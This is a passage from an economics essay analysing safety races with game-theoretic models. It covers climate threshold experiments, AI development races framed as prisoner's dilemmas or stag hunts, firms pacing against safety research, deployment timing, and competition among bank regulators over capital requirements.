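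A narrower range makes each chip more valuable. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after its €0.05 return, so it is worth buying only if €15 divided by the width of the range is at least €0.95, which means the range can be no wider than 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* with five ranges, each centred on 150, and ten groups per range.

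| Where the threshold could lie | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not make themselves safe still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. With a range only ten chips wider, every group suffered it. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges are the same as in the earlier paper and may come from the same sessions, so the new evidence is mainly in the three rows between them, which fit the prediction closely.

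Better knowledge of a danger may therefore change nothing until that knowledge passes some critical point. Real decision-makers may be in a worse position than the students, who at least knew that every value in the range was equally likely. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, the damage was greatest when the players did not know even the probabilities, which is the usual situation with a new technology. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when the damage grows gradually.

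These results are bleaker than Polborn's strictest equilibrium, partly because of how the experiment works. Each expensive chip costs the same and reduces the danger by the same amount, so if one is not worth buying, none is. In Polborn's example, each further one per cent of loosening is more dangerous than the last, so actors have a reason to stop partway. Contributions in the experiment also add up, which tempts each student to rely on the others, something nobody can do under the loosest-actor rule.

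Encouragingly, Barrett and Dannenberg's groups of ten students usually coordinated on a demanding target when they knew the threshold, while van Huyck's larger groups failed at a simpler task. Barrett and Dannenberg's students could make proposals beforehand, and 15 chips each was an obvious fair share. Van Huyck's students could not communicate. Talking seems to help when the only problem is coordination, but very little when each player would gain by breaking its word.

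### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Researchers draw the same distinction when they disagree about AI. Some treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race even if it trusted the other not to. Others treat it as a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which trust would be enough for both to hold back.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI receives A and the other B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below a half. (Here x is not a loosening level.) If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

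When both are at the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger than the left side. If coming first is worth 10 more than coming second and x is 0.2, accelerating gains 3. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma at a cost of 2 and a stag hunt at a cost of 4. Despite the report's title, its model allows either game, and the answer depends on how the countries judge the danger.

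*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation would bring the most growth but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. By contrast, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good for a country, even on selfish grounds.

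Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call the race a trust dilemma. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), they argue that racing raises the danger of both a war between great powers and a loss of control over AI, so restraint by both sides is the only sound strategy for rational states. In the RAND model's terms, they think c is large.

Roussel and colleagues try to calculate how large the loss has to be. In their model, two states either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant fields. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of C. In the harshest version, losing is worth nothing and C is the inverse of the prize ratio π.

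Their formulas give these results for two equally capable states when a small lead matters a great deal:

| Loss from catastrophe (C) | Best reply to a state that pauses | Best reply to a state that races |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race | Race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause | Race |
| Above 8.9 | Pause | Pause |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. In the third, each state pauses whatever its rival does, so neither needs to trust the other. If luck plays a larger role in the contest, both dividing lines fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

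Unequal states can produce another result, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both pause, this happens for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6. The leader is confident enough of winning to pause, while the laggard races because it is unlikely to win otherwise.

The RAND model puts the first dividing line in nearly the same place. With the same odds of winning and the same 15 per cent risk, it produces a stag hunt once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 2.1 times the prize. The main dispute is therefore about the size of that loss relative to the value of a lead. Someone who thinks a state would lose about as much in a catastrophe as it could gain by winning will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who thinks it would lose five times as much will see a problem of trust.

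The chance of catastrophe also matters, and the 15 per cent figure is weakly supported. Roussel and colleagues base it partly on a survey in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous outcome. The survey measures how many researchers are worried, not how dangerous a particular race is. If the risk is 5 per cent instead, the first dividing line rises from 1.6 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues also cite polls, open letters and new government institutes as evidence that concern about AI is growing, but a government can share that concern and still value victory highly enough to race.

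The models differ more in how a state responds to a rival that is already racing. In the RAND model, both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate always does the same. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's precautions matter. A state that pauses may still win, and if it does, the danger is gone. A state that fears the danger enough therefore pauses even against a racing rival, which it would never do under the loosest-actor rule.

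Both models implicitly assume that somebody still wins if both sides hold back, only more safely. If a pause instead means that nobody wins, a state that breaks it gains the whole prize, rather than only the half it didn't already expect to win. In the earlier game with strict and loose rules, this doubles the risk needed to deter a cheat, from 4.5 to 9.1 per cent at π = 0.1. A complete ban on a technology may therefore be harder to sustain than an agreement to develop it carefully.

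When rules can be loosened by degrees, the same race can be a problem of trust at one level of risk and a prisoner's dilemma at another. In Polborn's example with α = 3, two actors at a 20 per cent risk have a problem of trust, because each would accept 10 per cent if it knew the other would too. If they got down to 6.7 per cent, any further tightening would put them in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would then gain by loosening again.

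## Play over time: learning, monitoring and retaliation

In practice, rivals usually change their safety rules in steps rather than all at once. They loosen a little, see whether anything goes wrong, watch what the others do and respond. They may learn more about the danger as they go, and each can make its restraint depend on the others'.

### What survival teaches

Suppose all the actors have loosened to a common level x̂, no catastrophe has followed, and the contest is still undecided. In Polborn's model, survival doesn't change the incentive to loosen further, even though it may seem to show that further loosening is safer than they feared.

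Before anyone tries x̂, it is an equilibrium if, for every looser level y,

[1 − F(x̂)] · (1 + π/N) ≥ [1 − F(y)] · (1 + pπ)

where p is the chance that an actor wins if it alone moves to y. This is the condition from the basic model, with each payoff written as the chance of survival times the stake in surviving. Once the actors have survived at x̂, staying there carries no risk. The danger threshold must lie above x̂, so the chance of surviving a move to y is now [1 − F(y)] / [1 − F(x̂)], and the condition becomes

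1 + π/N ≥ (1 + pπ) · [1 − F(y)] / [1 − F(x̂)]

Multiplying both sides by 1 − F(x̂) gives back the original condition. A common level that held before the trial therefore still holds after it, and a further step that was tempting before is still tempting.

In the earlier two-actor example with π = 0.1, α = 3 and a common risk of 6.7 per cent, an actor that loosens by a further 10 per cent while the other does not lowers its expected payoff from −0.0200 to −0.0204. Once both have survived at the common level, the same step still lowers it, from 0.0500 to 0.0495. Both figures are higher than before because most of the danger has passed.

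If full loosening carried a 50 per cent risk at the outset, surviving a level with a 6.7 per cent risk raises the actors' confidence that no level is dangerous from 50 to about 54 per cent. But if there is a danger threshold, it must now lie in a shorter range. Loosening by another 10 per cent would have added 0.67 percentage points of risk before the trial, and carries a 0.71 per cent risk after it. F already allows for the possibility that the technology is harmless, so an actor that also lowers F because it survived is counting the same evidence twice.

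Before the trial, both actors would have preferred to stay at the safe level together. Once they have survived it, they know that x̂ is safe too and would gain nothing by tightening, so a reckless step that happens to turn out well becomes permanent.

### Near misses and reassuring evidence

The result changes if the actors learn something besides the fact that they survived. Suppose researchers find that each further step is only half as dangerous as everyone thought. The two actors in the example then loosen to about 1.9 times x̂. They run a further risk of 3.3 per cent if the finding is right, or 6.7 per cent, as much as the first time, if the original estimate was correct. Each reassuring discovery thus leads the actors to take a new risk, and several mistaken ones in a row could do more damage than one bad initial estimate.

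A near miss has the opposite effect. If the actors learn from it that further steps are twice as dangerous as they thought, they would stay at x̂ even if the contest became twice as decisive. They still wouldn't tighten their rules, because if there is a single danger threshold, x̂ has already proved safe.

Rivals may also learn from a near miss that there is no single threshold and that the danger recurs. A laboratory that handles a dangerous virus under lax rules runs the risk again every year, even after many safe years. If the risk is 3 per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 26 per cent. When the danger recurs like this, rivals who have survived so far would still gain by tightening their rules together, although under the loosest-actor rule none of them gains by tightening alone.

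When a danger recurs, survival can be a sound reason for optimism. Suppose the actors think the annual risk is equally likely to be 1 or 20 per cent, which gives an average estimate of 10.5 per cent. Ten quiet years would be unlikely at the higher figure, so after them the average estimate falls to about 3 per cent. The lower estimate may well encourage the actors to loosen safety rules further. How much they can infer from a clean record depends on whether the danger comes from crossing a threshold or from staying beyond it.

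### When a rival has time to catch up

Time also affects how much an actor gains from a lead. In Polborn's model, a lead lasts for the whole contest because the rival cannot respond. If the prize is instead an income that arrives over many years, a rival can match the looser rules and end the advantage. The rival loses nothing by matching and adds no danger, so its threat to match is credible.

When a rival can respond, the local test for a common level should count as gain only the income that the deviator earns before the rival catches up. The deviator would still lose everything in a catastrophe. Suppose two actors with π = 0.1 and α = 3 discount later income at 10 per cent a year. If the rival takes about a year to respond, a tenth of the prize's value arrives in that time, and the lowest equilibrium risk falls from 6.7 to 0.7 per cent. If the rival takes five years, the lowest equilibrium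 risk is 2.7 per cent. Quick responses can therefore achieve much of what an agreement would, provided that early leads do not last.

There is some evidence that people do respond to each other in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

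### A race against safety research

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* studies a richer version of this, in which the safe level itself moves. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research raises, at a steady rate g below 1, the safety threshold, which is the highest capability the world can handle. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below this threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes those who have survived so far. The hazard never falls as the leading firm moves further above the threshold, and it continues until safety research catches up, even if both firms pause.

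Each firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's, where a is larger than b. If both advance at full speed, their profits grow at a − b. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.

The firms can race at full speed whatever happens, or they can pace. If they are level at the safety threshold, pacing means that both advance at speed g, so they never run any risk. If one is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader chooses when to slow down and wait.

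Which of these can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard h. This is the constant hazard at which racing from the safety threshold would have the same value as it actually does. Fudenberg and Koh find three regimes, and the last column gives the cutoffs for one of their examples, with a = 2, b = 1 and g = 1/2.

| What can be an equilibrium | Effective hazard | In the example |
|---|---|---|
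| Racing, but not permanent pacing | Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 |
| Racing or pacing | From (1 − g)(a − b) to (1 − g)a | 0.5 to 1 |
| Pacing, but not racing in every situation | Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff compares the firms' outcomes when both race and when both pace. Racing makes their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b) but exposes them to the hazard h. The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races regardless. If the leader slows to the safe speed, it escapes the hazard for a while but loses (1 − g)a of growth. This loss is larger than in the joint comparison because the rival does not slow down too.

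The example has an effective hazard of 0.9 per unit of time, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 3 per unit. The unit of time is arbitrary. If the discount rate is a more familiar 10 per cent a year, one unit is thirty years and the effective hazard is 3 per cent a year.

If the firms are level at the safety threshold, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 to each and racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345, in units of thirty times current annual profit, so both would rather pace. But a firm that is slightly ahead, say exactly at the safety threshold with its rival 0.1 behind, cannot get both firms to pace by slowing down on its own.

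| What the leader does | What the rival does once level | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races from the start | Races | 0.3448 |
| Slows until the rival is level, then races | Races | 0.3396 |
| Slows and keeps to the safe speed | Paces too | 0.3699 |

While the leader waits, its own progress and its rival's cancel out, so its profit does not change. It avoids all danger while waiting, but then has to join the same race without its lead. The leader therefore loses slightly more than it gains by slowing down, unless the rival also slows down when it catches up.

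### Why low danger rules out restraint

Below the lower cutoff, no threat can make the firms pace forever. A firm that starts level and races always leads or ties, since its rival cannot move faster. It therefore faces the same hazard as in a joint race and earns at least as much profit, so it will not accept less than the value of a joint race. If h is 0.4 in the example, a joint race is worth 0.417 and pacing is worth 0.4.

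Polborn's actors also loosen further when the danger is low, but they often regret the result. Here both firms prefer the race, because they count only their own profits and a small hazard reduces those by less than faster growth raises them. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, a constant hazard of 0.4 is about 1.3 per cent a year, which gives a nearly even chance of disaster within fifty years. Everyone else may consider that far too high. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms considered the wider losses.

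Firms can also be too far past the safety threshold to be willing to pause. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Two firms that are already above it will pause only if safety research can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or a little under four years at a 10 per cent discount rate. If catching up would take longer, they prefer to keep racing, because pausing leaves them exposed to the hazard while their profits stop growing.

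Faster safety research widens the range in which pacing works. At g = 3/4 instead of 1/2, the two cutoffs in the example fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a constant hazard of 0.9 would rule out perpetual racing as an equilibrium. Faster safety research helps less if the hazard grows with the distance above safety, because it then also makes racing less dangerous. In that case, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the technology.

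### How the threat of racing sustains restraint

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that respond to all past play. Such firms can sustain pacing, in which both keep to the safe speed, by threatening that both will race forever if either departs from it. The threat works if pacing is worth at least as much as racing. It is credible if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm that breaks away gets a value of 0.345 instead of 0.4.

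A threat to race until disaster strikes is hard to believe for another reason. After a single breach, both firms would prefer to return to the safe speed, and they would probably agree to do so if they could talk. A rival that expected this would have less to fear from breaking the arrangement. The pacing strategy described earlier also works in the example, and it is less drastic because the firm that is behind races only until it has caught up.

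More cooperation between the firms can reduce safety. If they are patient enough and the hazard is constant and between the cutoffs, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns advancing beyond the safety threshold, each letting the other have a profitable lead later. Both firms earn more than they would by pacing, but they expose everyone to dangers that pacing would have avoided.

Firms may also hold back to keep receiving benefits rather than to avoid retaliation. In *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

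### Hidden progress

A threat to respond is useful only if a firm finds out what its rival is doing. AI companies often have internal models more capable than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The capability becomes visible to the rival, and starts to affect profits and danger, only when it is deployed.

A firm that secretly starts to race can build a lead during the lag before its new models appear. Its rival then responds but cannot close the gap when both are moving at full speed, so the lead lasts, and its value grows with the lag. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any lag, because breaking away would leave a firm no better off even if its rival never reacted. In between, if the hazard has a ceiling below the upper cutoff, there is a longest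 lag at which pacing can hold.

That length of time depends on the hazard and on how much profit the firms take from each other. The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's condition to constant hazards, with g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. In the mild case, a firm that races alone for a year raises its profit by 7 per cent and cuts its rival's by 3 per cent. In the fierce case, it nearly doubles its own profit and nearly halves its rival's. When both firms race, their profits grow at the same rate in the mild case as in the fierce one.

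| Rivalry | Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (a = 2, b = 1) | 3% a year | 18 years |
| Mild | 1.8% a year | 12 months |
| Fierce (a = 20, b = 19) | 3% a year | 6 months |
| Fierce | 1.8% a year | 3 weeks |

A few months of secrecy would hardly matter in the first case but would be enough to undermine pacing in the last. The lower cutoff is a hazard of about 1.7 per cent a year in all four cases, so when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, almost any secrecy would undermine it. Fierce rivalry also makes even a short lead valuable. These results probably understate the problem if an internal model can cause harm before its release, since the firms would then also fail to see some of the danger.

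### Waiting for the other to stop

Pacing firms can speed up and slow down, but in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* stopping is final. As with Polborn's unknown threshold, the danger comes only from advancing the technology. If both firms stop, they keep their profits and face no further risk.

There is a point in the race beyond which each firm would stop if it knew that its rival had stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at or before that point, because either firm can end it by stopping first and the other will follow immediately.

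Suppose instead that each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues to race and expose both of them to danger. If detection is slow enough, stopping first is worse than racing on, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless, since each would have stopped if it could have shown the other that it had done so.

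If detection is fast enough, the race eventually stops in every equilibrium, but each firm would still prefer to stop second. Both may therefore wait for confirmation that the other has stopped, which prolongs the race past the point where it would have ended under perfect observation. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under a technical condition on late payoffs, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average detection lag.

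Trust matters as well as speed of detection. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be the kind that never stops, even two firms that are willing to stop will race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. When trust is high, the chance that two willing firms race forever becomes very small.

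At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring may do harm even though a large one would help. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so a firm that would otherwise have stopped straight away waits for its rival to stop first. When detection becomes faster still, stopping first is safe enough for early stopping to become an equilibrium again.

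### Letting a rival test the technology

A firm may also wait in the hope of learning from its rival's mistakes. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can deploy their AI now, or test it first and decide in the next period. Deploying reveals whether the AI is safe, while testing gives a less certain result. An unsafe product harms society and exposes the firm to some liability, but the firm can withdraw it in the next period. A firm that deploys first keeps a larger share of the market if its rival enters later.

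In the main cases, deploying early would lose money if it brought no later advantage. If tests were perfectly reliable, the two firms would earn the most joint profit by waiting, since they would learn nothing extra from deploying. But competition can still make both deploy too early.

For example, suppose each product has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the later market is worth 100, and deploying first raises a firm's share of it from 50 to 70 per cent. This advantage matters only if both products are safe, because an unsafe rival would leave the market anyway. If the two risks are independent, both products are safe 64 per cent of the time, and deploying first is worth an expected 12.8. If the products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, it is worth an expected 16. If deploying early has an expected cost of 14, firms therefore race when their products are alike but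 not when the risks are independent. If both deploy early, neither gains market share and each loses an expected 14.

When tests are unreliable, similar products can instead make each firm wait for the other to go first, even when trying the technology would have raised their joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe product rises, firms go from deploying too early to deploying too little, and finally to not deploying early at all, whether or not they compete.

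When early deployment by both firms is one of several equilibria, fear of missing out can lead them both to rush. Neither firm would rush if it expected the other to wait. But a firm that expects its rival to deploy weighs the market share it would lose by waiting against what it could learn by watching. Good tests leave little to learn, so the lost share can matter more, and both firms rush because each expects the other to. Better testing can therefore make a race more or less likely.

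Waiting protects a firm here because a rival bears the harm from its own mistakes. If a rival's test caused a shared catastrophe, the cautious firm would suffer too, so the chance to learn from others is a much weaker reason for restraint.

### Preemption when waiting gives no protection

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, and its later version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, take this point further. Two players can deploy AGI at a cost I, and the technology is safe with probability s. If it is safe, the first to deploy gains V and the other gets nothing. If it is not, both lose D. The payoffs are:

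first to deploy: sV − (1 − s)D − I

second: −(1 − s)D

The loss from disaster, D, is the same whether a player is first or second, so it drops out when the player compares the two. The player deploys as soon as the prize, V, exceeds I/s, however large D is. With s = 0.9, I = 9 and D = 1,000, it deploys once the prize reaches 10, even though deployment has a positive expected value only above about 121. Doubling D raises the break-even prize to about 232 but leaves the deployment threshold at 10. The range between the two thresholds is the "suicide region" mentioned earlier.

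The disaster cancels out because Tan compares leading with following on the assumption that someone will certainly deploy at that moment, with the same chance of safety either way. Catching up in Polborn's model also adds no danger, but moving ahead of rivals does raise the risk, so a larger loss discourages it. Tan also assumes that safety improves with time, which is hard to reconcile with treating immediate deployment as certain. If both players waited until the chance of safety, s, had risen from 0.9 to 0.95, each would cut its expected loss from disaster from 100 to 50. Tan does not consider whether they could agree to wait, or maintain the delay by threatening to respond.

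Differences in confidence can make the race worse. Suppose a player believes that its own system would be safe 90 per cent of the time and its rival's only 80 per cent. With D = 1,000, deploying first reduces its expected loss by 100, more than ten times the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the technology had no economic value. If both players think their own system is safer, both have this reason to hurry, and it grows stronger as they worry more about disaster.

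Tan finds that monitoring can calm this race in its early stages. A leader that sees its rival is years from deployment can take its time. But if the laggard sees that the leader is about to finish, it may deploy an unsafe system first to avoid being left behind. A frustrated laggard takes a gamble much like this one in the model of Stafford and colleagues.

Tan also argues that a limited disaster, or warning shot, would slow the race only if it led to a change in the rules. If the players only come to believe that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, D rises but their decision to deploy stays the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a warning that raised the firms' estimate of the effective hazard from 0.4 to 0.6 would move them past the lower cutoff in the example and make pacing possible. Racing would still be an equilibrium at 0.6, so the firms would also have to expect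 each other to slow down.

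## When governments compete: bank regulation and AI rules

A government usually sets safety rules for firms it does not own. It gains from looser rules through the firms' profits, jobs and taxes, and its taxpayers often pay when a firm fails. Other countries may bear the rest of the loss. If a government's own country bears only a small share, its prize ratio is high, like that of a firm that is not liable for harm to others.

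Economists have studied this problem most closely in banking, where regulators compete and failures are common enough to provide evidence. But bank failures vary in size, and a country with strict rules avoids some of the damage from a lax neighbour. Models of bank regulation therefore differ from Polborn's, in which one actor's loosening can destroy everyone.

### What a capital requirement does

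The main safety rule for banks is the capital requirement, the minimum share of a bank's lending that its owners must fund with their own money. The rest can come from depositors. A lower requirement means a higher loosening level.

*Governance and Policy Challenges of Forming and Running a Supervisory and Regulatory Union* (Dell'Ariccia 2016) gives an example of a bank that can invest 1 unit in one of three projects. The safe project pays 2 with 90 per cent probability, the medium one pays 3.1 with 50 per cent, and the risky one pays 8.5 with 15 per cent. The safe project has the highest expected return, 1.8, compared with 1.55 for the medium one and 1.28 for the risky one. But the bank repays its depositors only if the project succeeds. If it fails, a public insurer repays them.

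If depositors earn no interest, the owners can expect to receive:

| Owners' share of the funding | Safe project | Medium project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.20 |

The owners prefer the risky project when their share is below 21 per cent and the safe one when it is above 37.5 per cent. Real requirements are much lower, partly because real banks spread their money over many loans. Owners usually dislike a high requirement because their own money costs more than insured deposits, so a regulator that cares about their profits has a reason to lower it.

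### Why separate regulators choose lax rules

That concern for profits is central to the best-known model of competing bank regulators. *Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001) assumes that each regulator cares about its banks' profits as well as the stability and efficiency of its banking system. A regulator may care about profits because the industry has captured it, or because it wants to help everyone in its country with a stake in the banks. The published version, *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006), concludes that competing regulators set standards too low.

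When a country tightens its bank rules, it makes its neighbour safer, because the neighbour's banks deal with sounder partners, but it also loses business to those banks. Its regulator ignores the benefit to the neighbour and worries about the lost business, so both effects lead to laxer rules.

A simplified version shows how this works. Let country i have loosening level xᵢ and its neighbour xⱼ, and let the regulator's payoff be

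xᵢ + m(xᵢ − xⱼ) − xᵢ²/2 − f · xⱼ²/2

The first term is what the country's banks save through looser rules, and the second is the business they take from foreign banks. The third is the damage from bank failures at home, and the fourth is the damage that spills over from the neighbour. Loosening slightly further adds 1 + m per unit to the benefits and xᵢ per unit to the damage at home, so a regulator acting alone stops at xᵢ = 1 + m.

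If the two regulators choose a level together, m drops out, because one country's gain in business is the other's loss. They also count the damage each does to the other, and stop at 1/(1 + f). Closer financial links raise both m and f:

| m and f | Level chosen separately | Level chosen jointly | Payoff, separately | Payoff, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
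| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.67 | −0.19 | 0.33 |

In this version, each regulator's best level of strictness does not depend on what the other does. The game is always a prisoner's dilemma when the countries have financial links. Unlike one of Polborn's actors, a bank regulator with a reckless neighbour still makes its own country safer by being strict, so the neighbour harms the country but does not lead its regulator to change the rules.

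### When countries form a regulatory union

In a regulatory union, a central agency sets one standard for all members and takes cross-border effects into account, but that standard may suit some countries badly. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez find that a union is most likely between similar countries, and they found in an earlier paper that closer financial links increase its benefits.

They also find that all members will prefer a union only if its standard is higher than the strictest that any of them had before. An average of the old standards would not be enough. Suppose two countries adopted the standard of the stricter one. The looser country would be worse off, because it would give up the level it had chosen as its best reply while its partner changed nothing. It therefore agrees only if its partner tightens too.

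In the next table, m = f = 0.5 and the countries put different weights on their banks' interests. These weights multiply the first two terms of the payoff.

| Weights on banks' interests | Levels chosen separately | Looser country's payoff outside a union | Its highest possible payoff in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.50 and 1.50 | −0.19 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 1.35 and 1.65 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
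| 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.20 and 1.80 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

In the second row, the looser country would accept a common level of up to about 1.30, which is stricter than the 1.35 its partner had chosen. In the third row, the looser country refuses any union because it gains too much from being the looser of the two.

Countries outside a union make agreement harder. The union's banks would lose business to banks from those countries, which would have less reason to join because they would benefit from the union's stricter rules without adopting them. Suppose the same cross-border effects, again with m = f = 0.5, are spread evenly over three equal countries. If all three act separately, each gets −0.19. If two form a union, they choose a level of 1.0 and get −0.03 each, while the third stays at 1.5 and gets 0.38, more than the 0.33 it would get by joining. A union of two may therefore prevent a union of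 three, even though all three would have gained by forming one at the start.

A union also has to find out what banks are doing. Dell'Ariccia describes research on a system where a central agency decides when to intervene but relies on national supervisors for information. If the supervisors are much more lenient than the agency, they may prefer not to investigate, because their findings could lead the agency to intervene against their wishes. Banks would then fear discovery less and could take more risk than before the union.

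### Rules that apply where the loan is made

The motive to take business from foreign banks depends on which country's rule a bank follows when it lends abroad. In Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, banks follow their home country's rule. Basel III, the current international agreement on bank capital, introduced reciprocity, under which a country's requirement applies to all loans made there, wherever the bank is from.

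Suppose two banks each lend 100 in a country with a 10 per cent capital requirement and 50 in a country with a 14 per cent requirement. If each bank follows its home country's rule on all its loans, the bank from the laxer country needs capital of 15 and its rival needs 21. Under reciprocity, each loan follows the rule of the country where it is made, so both banks need 17 and neither has an advantage.

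Bahaj and Malherbe (2021), in *The Cross-border Effects of Bank Capital Regulation*, argue that countries then compete for bank capital instead of market share. Suppose a country's banks have 5 of capital, and their profit margin on loans falls as they lend more:

| Capital requirement | Total lending | Margin on loans | Banks' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 80 | 2% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 50 | 5% | 2.5 |
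| 16.7% | 30 | 7% | 2.1 |

Raising the capital requirement from 6.25 to 10 per cent makes credit scarcer and the banks' capital more profitable, which attracts capital from abroad. Raising it further drives capital away. When a stricter rule attracts capital, some of it may come from the neighbour's banks, so each country is tempted to set a stricter rule than the two would choose together. Each is tempted to set a laxer one when strictness drives capital away.

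Bahaj and Malherbe expect regulators to set the adjustable part of the Basel requirement too high in normal times and too low in bad times, when capital is very scarce. They also point out that reciprocity is incomplete in practice and varies between regions.

An AI law could work similarly if it covered every system sold in a country, including those built elsewhere. Foreign developers could not then win customers there by following looser rules at home. But the law would not protect the country from an accident in a foreign laboratory, or remove the advantage of looser rules in a military race.

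### When competition makes rules stricter

Some countries have chosen bank rules well above the international minimum. Basel III requires high-quality capital equal to 7 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, but Switzerland required 10 per cent from its largest banks and did so ahead of schedule. Britain also wanted to exceed the minimum, but most of its EU partners objected. *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks* (Haufler and Maier, 2017) sets out to explain this behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with a race to the bottom.

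In the model, banks differ in how well they monitor the firms they lend to, but borrowers cannot tell good banks from bad ones. A higher capital requirement drives out the worst banks, which depend most on cheap insured deposits. Borrowers know that the remaining banks are better on average, and they pay more for a loan because better monitoring makes their projects less likely to fail. Introducing a small requirement where there was none can therefore raise a country's total bank profits.

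Governments in the model tighten until a further step would reduce their own banks' lending and move some business abroad. Foreign banks gain from that further step, as in the model of Dell'Ariccia and Marquez. But less total lending means less output, so foreign consumers lose. Weaker banks also enter the foreign market, and foreign taxpayers have to insure their deposits.

Haufler and Maier show that when one country tightens its standards, foreign consumers lose at least as much as foreign banks gain. Suppose that one such step gives foreign banks 100, while foreign consumers lose 110 and foreign taxpayers lose 40. If governments count only bank profits, each ignores a foreign gain of 100, and standards are too lax, as in the older models. If they count everyone equally, each ignores a net foreign loss of 50, and standards are too strict. If these effects stay fixed, standards switch from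 too lax to too strict when governments give consumers and taxpayers more than two thirds of the weight they give banks.

The race therefore reverses if we assume that governments care about consumers and taxpayers roughly as much as they care about bank profits, and that a failed bank harms only the country where it is located. Dell'Ariccia instead assumes that safer banks in one country make others safer too.

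The second assumption does not hold for a shared catastrophe. In Haufler and Maier's model, a country can protect its taxpayers by letting risky lending move abroad. A strict AI law that drove a dangerous project abroad might protect people at home from local accidents, but it would not protect them from an accident large enough to harm everyone. The model's other mechanism could apply more widely. If customers cannot tell safe AI products from unsafe ones, a country's reputation for strict rules might help its firms sell theirs.

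Haufler and Maier report that Swiss banks' share of European lending rose from less than 4 per cent in 2008 to 6.5 per cent in 2015, while the less strictly regulated German banks lost ground. This shows that strict rules and growth can go together. But the rise began during a crisis in which the large Swiss bank UBS needed public loans, so some of it may have been a recovery. Haufler and Maier also cite two studies in which international banks moved activity towards countries with laxer rules, so regulators have some reason to worry about losing business.

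### Which regulator's ambition matters

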